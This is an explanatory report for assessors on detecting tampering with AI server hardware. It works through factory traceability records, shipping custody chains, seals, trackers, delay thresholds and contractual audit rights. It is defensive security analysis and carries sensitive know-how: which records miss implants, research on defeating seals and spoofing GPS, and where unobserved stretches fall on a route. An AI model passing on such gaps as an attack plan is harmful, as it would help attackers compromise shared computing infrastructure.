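Boards that fail a test go to a repair bench, where a technician removes and replaces parts by hand. An assessor should examine this station most closely, because work there can look much like tampering. Ford includes the tools, the repair method and any retest in the record. A repaired board goes through some stations twice, so its history can contain more steps than the work order lists. If a board spent an hour at the bench but has no repair entry, the assessor should ask why.

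An assessor needs scrap counts to reconcile the parts a factory received with the parts it shipped. If 1,000 BMC chips came in and 980 left on boards, the factory should be able to account for the other 20. Missing boards matter too, since an attacker would want samples to practise on.

A factory's security department usually runs the door badge logs and cameras, so these records are partly independent of the production database. A badge log lists who opened a door, but not anyone who followed them in.

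### The rack line

On the rack line, workers scan the serial numbers of the boards, network cards and drives that go into each tray, then those of the trays, switches and power shelves that go into each rack. The resulting "as-built" list connects the machine in the data centre to all the earlier records. Staff often reload firmware at this stage, so the assessor needs the logs of both the first and last loading.

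Test stations add temperatures, coolant pressures and error counts from long runs under load. The packing station can add a weight, which could reveal an extra component but would have almost no chance of doing so in a two-tonne rack. River Loop Security (2018), a hardware security firm, repeats an online anecdote about a credit card company that weighed every device it received and found that this wasn't enough.

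ODMs rarely publish how long they keep these records. The periods below are rough estimates for a large server factory, based on the size of the data and the usual reasons for keeping it, such as warranty claims and tax.

| Record | Who usually controls it | Likely retention |
|---|---|---|
| Parts lots and certificates | ODM, with copies at the supplier | 5–10 years |
| Placement history | ODM | 3–10 years in the MES, weeks or months on the machine |
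| Optical and X-ray images | ODM | Weeks to six months, but results for years |
| Electrical test results | ODM, sometimes also the customer | 3–10 years |
| Firmware-loading log | ODM | 3–10 years in the MES, weeks or months on the machine |
| Device certificates | Chip maker or brand owner | Life of the device or longer |
| Repair log | ODM or its repair contractor | 3–10 years |
| Scrap counts | ODM's finance and production staff | 5–10 years |
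| Rack build and test records | ODM, often also the customer | 3–10 years |
| Design releases and changes | Whoever owns the design, with copies at the ODM | Life of the product plus several years |
| Door logs | ODM's security staff or the landlord | 3–12 months |
| Video | ODM's security staff or a guard company | 30–90 days |

### How IPC-1782 joins the records

The main industry standard for connecting such records is IPC-1782, from the electronics trade association IPC. It arranges data as a tree, with the finished server at the top, its boards and other subassemblies below, and each board linked to its materials and the processes it went through. An assessor can start from a server's serial number and trace it to a board, then to a reel, then to a supplier's batch. The search also works in reverse, so if one component turns out to be altered, the factory can list every other board that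 used the same reel.

To save space, the tree stores each reel's details once, and every board that used the reel points to that entry. Editing the entry changes the apparent history of thousands of boards, and the system has no second copy to compare it against.

The standard has four levels for materials and four for processes, and customers can mix them. The table follows Ford's description of the 2016 draft. IPC's *Standard for Manufacturing and Supply Chain Traceability of Electronic Products* (2023), the current edition, still has four levels.

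| Level | Materials | Processes | Time to produce a report | Retention after the product's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Basic | Part numbers and incoming orders for each work order | Significant exceptions for each batch | 48 hours | 1 year |
| 2, Standard | Reel or unit IDs for each work order | Common key settings, exceptions and test results for each board | 24 hours | 3 years |
| 3, Advanced | Reel or unit IDs loaded for each board | All key settings, exceptions and test results for each board | One shift | 5 years |
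| 4, Comprehensive | The exact materials on each board | Every available measurement and test result | Live access | 7 years |

For a server with a five-year working life, the draft would therefore require the factory to keep records for six to twelve years. But "life of product" is vague, and a factory might count from the end of production instead, so the contract should define the term.

The levels also differ in what the standard calls data integrity, which ranges from "3 sigma" at Level 1 to "9 sigma" at Level 4. By the usual manufacturing convention, 3 sigma means that nearly 7% of entries may be wrong, while 6 sigma, the figure for Level 3, means about three in a million. A mismatch in Level 1 records is therefore most likely a typing mistake, but one in Level 3 records is worth following up. Sigma measures only accidental errors, so even Level 4 records could contain a careful forgery.

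A factory that says it follows IPC-1782 may have fewer records than an assessor hopes for. The standard is voluntary, and the customer and supplier agree on the level of traceability. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reported that the committee wanted factories to adopt traceability for its merits, not because of a mandate. Servers and other business equipment generally belong to IPC's Class 2, for which the draft recommends levels from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. At the low end of that range, a factory could record only the significant problems in each batch and save no test results for individual boards. Ford adds that when people need traceability data, they often find that someone cut it from the specification to save money.

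### NIST's work on linking companies

IPC-1782 grew out of a single factory's records, although later editions also cover goods moving between sites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on linking the records of different companies. Its draft *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each company write a record when it makes, assembles, ships, receives or starts using an item, and link that record to the one before it. Companies can protect the records with a hash, a code that is computed from the data and changes if anyone edits them. The draft has no equivalent of IPC's levels, and leaves retention periods to whichever group of companies adopts it.

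NIST published the final version in September 2026. Pease, Wallace and colleagues write in *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* that it needs no central database and lets a company disclose only what a buyer needs. In theory, a developer could trace a controller chip from its maker to the rack without access to anyone's production database.

Such traceability is still some way off. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* reports that the accompanying software was awaiting approval for release when the final text came out. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), had objected that the draft would require companies to track and securely store an "immense volume of data".

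A parallel NIST project on chips is at an even earlier stage. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi) summarises a January 2026 workshop that included Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and Micron. The companies were willing to agree on common terms but reluctant to expose proprietary data, and they did not agree on who should pay. One group aimed to agree within six months on the minimum data an automated audit would need. NIST planned to begin a prototype in 2026 and probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

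An assessor examining a rack delivered in 2026 shouldn't expect a NIST-style chain of records, but a developer could reasonably ask for one in its next purchase contract.

### An extra part on one board

If someone uses a placement machine to add a component to a single board, the machine's log should include a part that is missing from the bill of materials. If a technician adds it by hand, the board's route history may show a bench visit or a gap in time with no matching entry in the repair log. Images taken after the visit should differ from earlier ones, and the board's electrical measurements might stand out from those of neighbouring boards.

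The assessor should ask for the inspection images as well as the results. Inspection software mostly checks positions that are supposed to hold a part, so a board with an extra part elsewhere can pass. But many differences between boards are innocent. River Loop Security points out that boards often have empty positions because makers use one design for several models or want the freedom to switch components. If a position is filled on one board and empty on the next, the work order may explain why.

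All the records will match if the part was added after the last inspection, and they may match if the addition is inside a chip's package. d’Antoine explains in *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* that an X-ray taken from above won't show such an addition while the chip is on the board. A side view of the removed chip probably would, but no factory removes good chips to inspect them.

A factory's X-ray images are also limited as evidence because a production line takes them to check solder, and takes far fewer than a detailed assessment needs. In one assessment that d'Antoine describes, a team took about 950 X-ray images of each board, roughly half of them just for the communications ports, and analysed every image twice. At that rate, the 36 superchip boards in one GB300 NVL72 rack would need about 34,000 images.

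### A substituted part from a supplier

In this case the factory may be honest. A reel arrives with a genuine-looking label, staff scan it, and every later record repeats the information on the label. Level 4 traceability doesn't reveal that the reel is wrong, because it only shows precisely which boards received parts from it.

Any conflict would be between different companies' records. The ODM's receiving log may give a batch code that the original maker never used, or that the maker shipped to a different customer. Two factories may have received reels with the same supposedly unique number. An optical image might show chip markings that differ from those the maker used for that batch. If a part has its own key, the assessor can ask whether the part's certificate is on the chip maker's list.

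An unapproved substitution is not proof of tampering, because manufacturers often switch parts when prices rise or stocks run out. A good factory records each planned switch as a deviation, with the customer's approval. The assessor can compare those approvals with the placement history and focus on the switches nobody approved, though some of these will reflect poor record-keeping.

If someone altered the parts at the original maker before the maker assigned a batch code, every record from the maker to the server rack will agree, because the code is genuine and the parts did come from where the label says.

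### An altered firmware image

Firmware is the easiest of the four cases to check from records, if the assessor can get a fingerprint of the correct file from outside the factory. The fingerprint in the programming station's log should match the one the firmware's owner computed when it released the file. If they differ, either the factory loaded a different file or someone wrote down the wrong version.

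Ford refers to a checksum. A simple checksum is good at catching accidental damage, but a capable attacker can alter a file without changing its checksum. Doing this with a cryptographic hash is much harder. If the factory logged only checksums, the assessor should ask for the file itself and compute a hash.

Comparing the log with what is now in the chip is harder. River Loop Security found that firmware read from Supermicro boards often differed from the file Supermicro distributed, for harmless reasons such as saved settings and the way flash memory fills unused space. The firm wrote its own tools to separate code changes from other differences.

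But if the attacker changed the firmware before its owner approved and signed it, the official file is the altered one, and the release record, the factory log and the chip all match. This has happened with ordinary software in Operation ShadowHammer, one of d'Antoine's examples, where attackers planted malicious code in an ASUS update tool that carried ASUS's genuine signature.

Access to source code doesn't fully solve this. d'Antoine quotes a 2019 report in which the British centre that examines Huawei equipment said it could not be confident that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. The centre needed a build process that turns the same source into the same file every time. An assessor should ask whether the BMC firmware's owner has such a process and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the build.

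### A changed design file

After the Bloomberg story, Supermicro's chief executive argued that if a contractor modified a design, the alterations would not match the other design elements (quoted in d'Antoine). This is a fair point about a change made at a single contractor, because the bare-board maker, the placement programmer and the test engineer all work from versions of the same design. If only the board maker's copy changes, the electrical test may fail, or the optical inspection may flag the difference. The board maker's file will also differ from the one the customer approved.

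The argument fails if someone changes the master file before the placement program, inspection settings and test limits are derived from it. All three then match the altered design, and every unit passes. To find the change, the assessor needs an earlier copy of the design from another source, or a list of design changes that names an engineer and gives a reason for each. A change with no reason is suspicious, but a competent attacker would supply one that looks routine.

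Tampering inside a chip is even harder to detect. d'Antoine mentions a University of Michigan proof of concept for a tiny malicious change made to a processor at the chip plant, and thinks probably only detailed microscopy of an opened chip would reveal it. The server factory's records begin long after the chip is made, so tampering at the chip plant wouldn't create a discrepancy in them.

### The suspect keeps the records

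In most of these cases, the company under suspicion wrote the records and still stores them. Logs that agree are not independent evidence if the same administrator can edit them all in one manufacturing execution system (MES). Automation reduces mistakes but gives little protection against that administrator.

Late entries are particularly hard to judge because they are often legitimate. IPC's *Standard for Manufacturing and Supply Chain Traceability of Electronic Products* (2020) uses a format that allows staff to add data after production ends, for example when more detail becomes available. An assessor should therefore ask for both the time of each event and the time someone recorded it. A repair entry written three months after the repair, and two days after the assessor's first email, should be investigated further.

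The 2023 edition's sections on tamper-proof event records and tamper-evident shared data are in its chapter on goods moving between sites, so an assessor should ask separately how a factory protects its internal production logs. According to the same edition, production data need not leave the organisation.

The simplest remedy is to send the customer a copy of each record as the work happens. An insider who wanted to change the history later would then have to change the customer's copy too. Factories may refuse to hand over so much detail about their methods, but they can send hashes instead, which cost almost nothing to produce and reveal almost nothing. Each night the ODM would compute a hash of the day's logs and send it to the customer. If a dispute arose a year later, the ODM would produce the logs for that day, and the customer would recompute the hash to see whether anyone had edited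 them.

Signed logs work in a similar way. A test station signs each result with a secret key, so nobody can alter the result afterwards without the key. If the ODM's administrators can use that key, the signature mainly protects the ODM from outsiders.

Neither method ensures that an entry was true when it was recorded. Pease and colleagues list dependence on the integrity of individual contributors among the limitations of NIST's framework. If a technician logs a clean repair while adding an implant, the hash will show only that the false entry hasn't been changed since.

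Images held by the brand owner are better in this respect because they record the object itself. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple inventories the components of each server that runs its AI service and photographs them at high resolution during manufacture, before sealing the machine and activating a tamper switch. Staff check the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. This is Apple's own description, and images won't reveal a part altered before the first photograph, but these records give an assessor more evidence than a factory's pass marks.

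Apple designs those servers itself, which makes such control easier. Under its newer arrangement with Google, Apple is closer to a developer that rents hardware. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet, so it can add entries but not quietly change old ones. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, the software checks also rely on hardware from at least two vendors. The ledger makes it hard to add an unlisted machine to the fleet, but someone could have altered a listed machine before Apple recorded it.

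An Intel engineer told a NIST workshop that the company's Transparent Supply Chain programme aims to give customers data on the origin and integrity of components (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, 2025). Dell offers servers with a signed certificate that lists the major components present at the factory, so a buyer can check for swaps on arrival. Such a certificate can reveal a replaced network card, but not a component that doesn't report itself to the server, as most implants presumably wouldn't.

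### Which records to request first

Before negotiating access to factory records, the assessor should have the developer ask the factory to stop deleting them. A factory can agree to this without handing anything over, so it has less reason to refuse. The request should include the servers' serial numbers and approximate build dates, since no factory will preserve all its records.

The dates below use the estimates above and assume that an ODM finished the server on 1 September 2026. The video is probably gone by the time a rack has been shipped overseas and entered service.

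| Priority | Record | Reason to ask | Likely deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Video and door logs for the repair, firmware and packing areas | They can place a person beside the machine, and production staff usually don't control them | Video by 1 December 2026, door logs by 1 September 2027 |
| 2 | All optical and X-ray images of the boards, including passes | The assessor can look for added or swapped parts without relying on the factory's verdict | By 1 March 2027 |
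| 3 | Original logs from the placement and programming machines | They can expose later edits to the MES | By 1 March 2027 |
| 4 | Route, repair and electrical test history for each serial number | Unexplained visits and odd measurements show which boards to open | From September 2029 |
| 5 | Firmware hashes, with the names of whoever built and signed each file | The firmware's owner can check them without visiting the factory | From September 2029 |
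| 6 | Reel batches, certificates and scrap counts | The original makers can confirm what they shipped | From September 2031 |
| 7 | Design release history, plus any copy held outside the ODM | An older copy may be the only record that conflicts with a changed master file | Several years after the model's retirement |

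## Custody records in shipping, warehouses and customs

A factory's records end when the crate leaves its loading dock. After that, an assessor needs the chain of custody, the documented sequence of who held the crate, where and when. No company keeps the whole sequence. Each holder records what it needs for billing, insurance claims or customs, so the assessor has to combine records from perhaps ten companies and look for hours that none of them covers.

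### By air from Taiwan to an American data centre

Aircraft carried more than two thirds of AI-related trade by value in 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. STAT Times' *Flying compute economy* reported a share of 56% for servers alone. Kathy Liu of the Taiwanese freight forwarder Dimerco said in STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?* that a fully equipped rack costs close to $4 million. At that price, the 320 racks Dimerco recently sent on several Boeing 747 freighters would be worth nearly $1.3 billion.

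A freight forwarder arranges the journey and hires the airlines, warehouses and truckers. The table follows one crate from the factory to the data centre.

| Holder | Records it typically keeps | Who can ask for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Factory dock | Packing list, crate weight, photographs, seal number, dock video | The ODM's customer |
| Freight forwarder | Its own waybill, inspection photographs, warehouse scans, driver log | Whoever hired the forwarder |
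| Airline cargo terminal in Taiwan | Time of acceptance, weight, security screening result, pallet number, video | The forwarder, through the airline |
| Airline | Master waybill, loading plan, departure and arrival times | The forwarder |
| Cargo terminal in the United States | Unloading time, damage reports, release time, video | The forwarder, through the airline |
| Customs broker | Import entry, release messages, notice of any examination | The importer |
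| Customs service | Scan images, examination notes | Rarely anyone outside government |
| Bonded warehouse or forwarder's hub | Receipt and release times, shelf location, door logs, video | Whoever hired the forwarder |
| Trucker | Bill of lading, seal number, driver's hours, location trace | Whoever hired the trucker |
| Integration centre or data centre | Delivery receipt, seal check, photographs | The developer or its cloud company |

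A waybill is the receipt and contract for a shipment. The forwarder issues one for each customer's goods, while the airline's master waybill may cover several customers' goods. The airline can therefore prove that a pallet flew, but the forwarder's list is needed to show which crates were on it.

Whoever pays the freight forwarder usually has the right to see its records. If the developer buys its racks "delivered", the ODM hires the forwarder, and the developer has no contract with most of the companies in the table. If the developer or its cloud company collects the racks at the factory, it can write the record-keeping terms itself.

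Airport security screening is of limited use to an assessor. Screeners look for explosives, and a dense two-tonne rack is hard to X-ray, so they may rely on other methods or on the shipper's vetted status. Dimerco's own checks before pick-up are probably better evidence, since its staff inspect the goods, verify the packing list and take photographs. However, the photographs show only the outside of the crate or, at best, the outside of the rack.

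A rack's longest stop may come after the flight. Dimerco uses hubs in Singapore and San Francisco to deliver equipment in the order a data centre needs it. It also offers bonded storage, where imports wait before duty is paid, which lets a customer redirect equipment from one project to another. A rack could wait in such a building for weeks because the data centre's cooling isn't ready. The records would show no problem, although the rack would have spent more time there than in all the other places combined.

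Customs officers can also open the crate legitimately. In the United States, they often examine cargo at privately run sites, where the site's workers move and unpack it. The importer must keep its entry papers for five years, so evidence that an examination took place should outlast any video of it.

### Through Ciudad Juárez and back over the border

Nearly 94% of Mexico's computer-server exports go to the United States, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. A crate of Taiwanese trays bound for Juárez either flies to Mexico or lands in Los Angeles and continues by truck.

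The route can change from one week to the next. STAT Times describes three routes that the forwarder Flexport set up for an AI infrastructure company shipping from Hanoi to Guadalajara. One used freighters through Doha or Luxembourg, one went through Los Angeles and on by bonded truck, and one connected in Shanghai with Flexport's chartered 747 to Los Angeles. The alternatives worked as intended when trouble in Middle Eastern airspace stopped the Doha and Luxembourg flights. Each route involves a different set of record holders, and the Shanghai route takes the cargo through a Chinese airport. An assessor needs to know which route a particular crate took, since it may differ from the one in the contract.

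On the Los Angeles route, the airport terminal hands the crate to a bonded trucker, who can carry it across the United States without anyone paying US duty. A customs document covers the trip, but US rules allow up to 30 days for it, so a customs record of an on-time arrival is almost worthless as evidence that no one tampered with the crate. At the border, a local driver usually takes over the trailer, and a Mexican customs broker files the import declaration, called a *pedimento*. Officers on either side of the border can stop the truck.

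Workers at the plant in Juárez unpack the crate and put the trays into a rack, which leaves under a new number. Only the plant's receiving log connects the crate number on the inbound waybill to the tray serial numbers in the outbound rack. If staff scanned the crate but not the trays, the assessor can't link the inbound records to the outbound ones.

The finished rack then goes north by truck. Foxconn sends its products through Santa Teresa, New Mexico, across the border from its plant, according to an interview by the public broadcaster KRWG (2026). Shorter opening hours at El Paso's Bridge of the Americas have pushed other trucks to Santa Teresa, so an unexpected crossing point on a customs entry may have an ordinary explanation. US customs scans many trucks at the border and keeps the images, but officers use them to look for drugs and people, and an extra chip would be far too small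 to see.

The Dallas Fed compares Wiwynn's plants on either side of the border to the "twin plant" model that the planners of the 1994 North American trade agreement had in mind. Wiwynn's records should be easy to link because the same company ships and receives, but this also means that nobody independent checks the seal at either end.

### Seals, shock sensors and trackers

A seal should show afterwards that someone got in, even if it didn't keep them out. Members of CTPAT, a voluntary US customs programme for companies that move goods across the border, must follow its rules on seals. CTPAT's *Seal Security Procedures* (2021) calls for a log of every seal, photographs of the seal in place, and a seal number that the shipper prints on the shipping papers and sends to the recipient before departure. Drivers record each stop and inspect the seal before setting off again. If customs officers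 break the seal, the driver reports who did so and the new seal's number, and the shipper adds that number to the log. A new seal number is therefore normal if the log records the reason, but otherwise the assessor should find out who opened the load.

An intact seal proves much less than most people assume. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which develops US nuclear weapons, spent years trying to open seals and close them again without detection. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, covered 198 seals beyond the team's first batch. Johnston (2006), in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, then gave results for 244 designs:

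| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but neither a higher price nor advanced technology added much security. About 19% of the designs had a role in nuclear safeguards. The results are two decades old and the attackers were specialists, but an SL5 attacker would also employ specialists.

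Tamper-evident bags have similar problems. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) describes five ways to hide that someone has opened a security bag for ballots, at least three of which need no help from the manufacturer.

Johnston says simple countermeasures usually exist, but inspectors have to know the particular seal's weaknesses and have seen examples of attacks. A worker on a data centre's dock will mostly check the number and look for obvious damage, so the data centre should keep the cut seals for a laboratory to examine a sample later. Johnston's team also designed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret when installed and erase it when they detect an opening. An intruder can hide the opening of an ordinary seal by removing the sign of tampering, but with an anti-evidence seal would have to restore the erased secret.

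Much air freight is harder to seal because it has no container door. A rack in a wooden crate often travels on an open aircraft pallet under a net. The truck's seal comes off at the airport, and unless the buyer pays for seals on the crate itself, the shipment has no seal until it is on the next truck.

Dimerco fits shock and tilt indicators, which change permanently if someone drops or tips a crate. They protect against damage claims but provide little evidence of tampering, because rough handling can trigger them and a careful intruder would not. An electronic logger is more useful because it records when each event happened. Some loggers also detect light, so one inside a crate can record the minute the lid came off, unless the intruder worked in the dark or altered the logger.

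A location tracker records its own movements, which are not necessarily those of the cargo. Johnston calls satellite positioning great for navigation but unsuitable for high security, because ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin. Johnston's team found that unsophisticated attackers could feed a receiver a false position with widely available equipment. The radio tags that warehouses use to count stock were also easy to defeat. Starting with no knowledge of them, the team demonstrated five ways to do so in two weeks, with less than $20 in parts. Even an accurate location record could show only that a truck spent ten hours in a lay-by, not whether anyone opened the trailer.

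### Security standards aimed at thieves

Logistics firms that handle expensive cargo often have certificates from the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), a group of manufacturers, carriers and law enforcement bodies. TAPA has separate standards for warehouses, trucking and truck parks. The trucking standard covers areas including drivers' integrity, cargo compartments, tracking and route risk, according to DNV's *TAPA TSR Certification*. *TAPA EMEA updates supply chain security standards* (Kühl, 2026) reports that revised warehouse and trucking standards came into force on 15 September 2026 and that the trucking rules now combine all vehicle types in a single standard.

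Outside firms such as DNV and DQS carry out the audits. A certificate lasts three years, and DQS stresses that it applies to a site, not a company, so an assessor should check that the address on the certificate matches the warehouse that held the crate. The assessor should also ask who did the audit, because TAPA's *Facility Security Requirements* (2023) allows self-audits, in which the authorised auditor can be the logistics firm's own employee.

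That 2023 warehouse standard requires cameras at the docks, logs of drivers and vehicles, and a count of the pieces at each handover. The operator need only keep video and visitor logs for 30 days, alarm records for 60 and door access records for 90. If a crate left such a warehouse on 1 September 2026, the operator could have deleted the video by 1 October and the last door records by 30 November. But the standard also requires the logistics firm to show the buyer its certificate and, "where appropriate", evidence that it met the requirements.

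TAPA describes its primary focus as theft prevention, and many of its rules make sense only as measures against theft. Exit searches and transparent rubbish bags help catch people taking goods out, but not someone bringing an implant in. Theft also causes a shortage, so the count at the next dock is wrong, the customer complains, and someone saves the video. If someone opens a crate and returns it, the count is still correct, so nobody complains and the video is deleted on schedule.

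Cages and cameras hinder both kinds of intruder, and the standard requires warehouses to assess the risk of unauthorised access to cargo. It also restricts shipping papers to staff who need them, which makes it harder to pick out one developer's crate. But these measures depend on warehouse staff trying to keep intruders out, and staff will probably open the cage for officers who arrive with a legal order.

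### States that reach the cargo

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips they thought might be diverted to China. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carries the story, which relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the server supply chain. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers. Two of those people said that in one 2024 case, there were large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

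US investigators have used trackers for decades, but their use in chip shipments is relatively new (Fortune, 2025). Agents sometimes get a judge's warrant to install a tracker and sometimes only administrative approval. They may tell a company about the tracker if it isn't under suspicion, or they may install it without the company's knowledge. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative.

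Putting a tracker inside a server without the buyer's knowledge requires the same access as interdiction, although these operations targeted suspected smugglers and a tracker gives nobody control of the server. Reuters' sources in the supply chain didn't know where on the route the trackers were installed or who installed them. They knew about the trackers because people had found them. Resellers in China said they routinely searched diverted servers, and US prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that smugglers repackaged such machines. The finds show that a physical search can detect hidden devices, at least those the size of a phone. An assessor who finds a hidden device in a delivered server should consider that it might belong to a friendly government.

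Shipments have also been intercepted for espionage. In a leaked 2010 document, a US National Security Agency manager described intercepting network equipment on its way to surveillance targets, adding implants, resealing it and sending it on, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) and Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014).

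### How long an unexplained gap has to be

Microsoft says people who intercept hardware need to move quickly because shipping delays may arouse suspicion. A delay is less likely to do so if shipments that nobody has tampered with are often just as late.

Suppose a crate of compute trays flies from Taiwan to Los Angeles and goes by bonded truck to Juárez, and the finished rack then goes to a data centre in central Texas. Assume an attacker needs at least six hours to remove the goods, alter them and return them. The hours below are illustrative and exclude time inside the Juárez plant, which factory records should cover. "Unobserved" means the longest stretch in which no evidence outside the holder's control, such as a sensor reading or another company's video, shows that the goods stayed closed.

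| Stage | Planned hours | Recorded hours | Hours late | Longest unobserved stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder's warehouse, Taiwan | 18 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Airline terminal, Taiwan | 10 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Flight to Los Angeles | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal and customs, Los Angeles | 24 | 33 | 9 | 5 |
| Bonded truck to the border | 24 | 26 | 2 | 10 |
| Border to the Juárez plant | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
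| Juárez plant to the US side | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Truck to the data centre | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 109 | 135 | 26 | |

The bonded truck and the border crossing together take 35 hours, which fits IELP Blog's figure of under two days from Los Angeles to Mexico. The northbound crossing is set at four hours to allow for queues and inspections. *Ciudad Juarez*, a page from American Industries Group, which helps manufacturers set up there, puts the drive from many plants to US customs at about 20 minutes.

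An assessor who looks only for delays would investigate the two airline terminals. The flight left Taiwan seven hours late, which anyone can confirm from public flight data. Suppose the broker's messages show that customs held the shipment in Los Angeles for six hours, leaving three hours unexplained. Neither terminal then has an unexplained delay long enough for the assumed attack.

The truck was only two hours late, but its trip included by far the longest unobserved stretch. US rules require a driver to take ten hours off after at most eleven hours of driving, and Los Angeles to El Paso is about 800 miles, so the schedule includes a stop long enough for the attack. The attacker wouldn't have to delay the shipment. The assessor should start with the driver's log, the seal check after the stop and any video from the truck park.

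A delay would have to be much longer than the six hours an attacker needs to be persuasive evidence of tampering on its own. Suppose stays at the Los Angeles terminal follow a bell curve with a mean of 24 hours and a standard deviation of 8 hours. About 23 in every 100 untouched crates would then be at least six hours late. To flag fewer than one in 100 untouched crates, the assessor would have to set the threshold at a delay of about 19 hours, roughly three times what the attacker needs. Real freight delays include occasional waits of several days, so the threshold should probably be even higher.

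Lateness is still useful alongside other evidence. A three-hour gap means little alone, but it means much more if a light sensor recorded an opening during it, or if the seal number changed without a log entry. The assessor should convert every timestamp to one time zone before calculating delays or gaps. Los Angeles is 15 or 16 hours behind Taiwan, depending on the season, so a system that logs local time can easily produce a false gap.

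### What a buyer can arrange in advance

A buyer who plans the shipment can get much better evidence than an assessor could recover later, but current AI security standards give the buyer little help. The supply-chain controls in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use, and the draft repeats NIST's advice that changed packaging is a reason to inspect. None of the controls specifically covers carriers, seals or routes.

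The contract should name the permitted carriers and require approval for any substitute. Dimerco, for instance, works with seven airlines on AI infrastructure, including Air China Cargo, the freight arm of China's state-owned flag carrier. Developers should know before the flight which carrier will be used, even if some wouldn't object to this one. Using fewer carriers conflicts with another suggestion in the NIST draft, that having several logistics providers can reduce the effect of a disaster. A short list of approved alternatives is a reasonable compromise.

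A direct flight avoids the terminals where cargo would otherwise change planes. Assembled racks usually need direct routes on freighters, according to the logistics firm CEVA, so arranging one depends mostly on price and space. Space is the harder part, since aircraft between Asia and the United States are about 90% full, according to Dimerco. On the road, a second driver would eliminate the ten-hour stop in the example. The buyer could also require fixed routes and random checks that trucks are on schedule, both of which were in draft CTPAT rules for truckers, according to FreightWaves.

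The factory should send seal numbers straight to the data centre, through a different channel from the shipping papers. If someone replaces a seal and edits the papers to match, the new number will still differ from the one the data centre received. Photographs of each seal can be sent the same way, and the customs broker should report any replacement directly to the buyer. The contract should require every warehouse and trucker to keep video, door logs and location traces until the buyer has inspected the machines, because TAPA's 30-day retention period may expire before the crate is opened.

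An escort can watch a truck during stops and sign a record that doesn't depend on the trucker. Escorts are less useful at airports, where they may have to wait outside the cargo area. While they wait, light loggers and seals on the crate itself have to show whether anyone opened it.

The buyer can also make its machines harder to pick out. If a cloud company orders 200 identical racks and randomly assigns 20 to a developer after they arrive, an attacker who alters one rack has a 10% chance of reaching the developer. For a better-than-even chance, the attacker would have to alter seven, and somebody could notice each alteration. This pooling works badly for custom racks, and it may mean a longer wait in a warehouse. The importer also has to name the true consignee to customs, so a state that can read those papers will learn where all 200 racks are going, though not which 20 the developer will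 use.

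## Factory visits by contract or certification

Careful shipping doesn't protect against tampering that happened at the factory. To judge the factory, an assessor would want to walk the assembly line, watch repairs and have staff retrieve the histories of a few boards during the visit. But a private company can refuse any visitor it hasn't agreed to admit, and an ODM's agreements are usually with someone other than the AI developer.

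### Who has promised access to whom

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud company. The cloud company bought them from a server brand or a chip company, which hired an ODM to build them, and the ODM bought boards and power supplies from part makers. Each of these four contracts can include an audit right, but it normally belongs to the buyer under that contract.

| Contract | Who may inspect | What they can usually see | Whose agreement the developer's assessor needs |
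|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud company | Developer, sometimes through an auditor | Security records, occasionally a data centre | The developer's, and often the cloud company's |
| Cloud company and brand or chip company | Cloud company | Product tests and quality records | The cloud company's and the brand's |
| Brand or chip company and ODM | Brand or chip company | The production line and its records | The cloud company's, the brand's and usually the ODM's |
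| ODM and part maker | ODM | The part maker's line, or only its certificates | Every company's in the chain |

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI servers, has publicly filed redacted versions of two contracts with the US securities regulator. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal", meaning that OpenAI rents whole physical machines. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has an exhibit of security standards. A CoreWeave clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* obliges the company to take appropriate steps to make its vendors comply with such standards, but only "to the extent applicable to their scope of performance". This is a flow-down, a term that obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. It is weak for an assessor's purposes because an ODM could argue that standards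 for running a data centre don't apply to soldering boards.

When a customer asks to audit a cloud company, the company often offers a SOC 2 report instead. In this report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the cloud company's own controls. It usually excludes controls at suppliers, so even a report that finds no problems is almost no evidence about a server factory.

Nvidia, which is nearer the factory, has the broadest published inspection terms. The terms of an undated purchase order allow it to inspect and test everything from raw materials to end products, before, during and after manufacture. If it does so at the seller's premises, the seller must provide reasonable facilities and help without charge. Nvidia may also accept or reject goods based on a sample. These terms are about as broad as an assessor could want, but the clause names only Nvidia. Nvidia's big ODMs have probably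 negotiated their own agreements, which aren't public.

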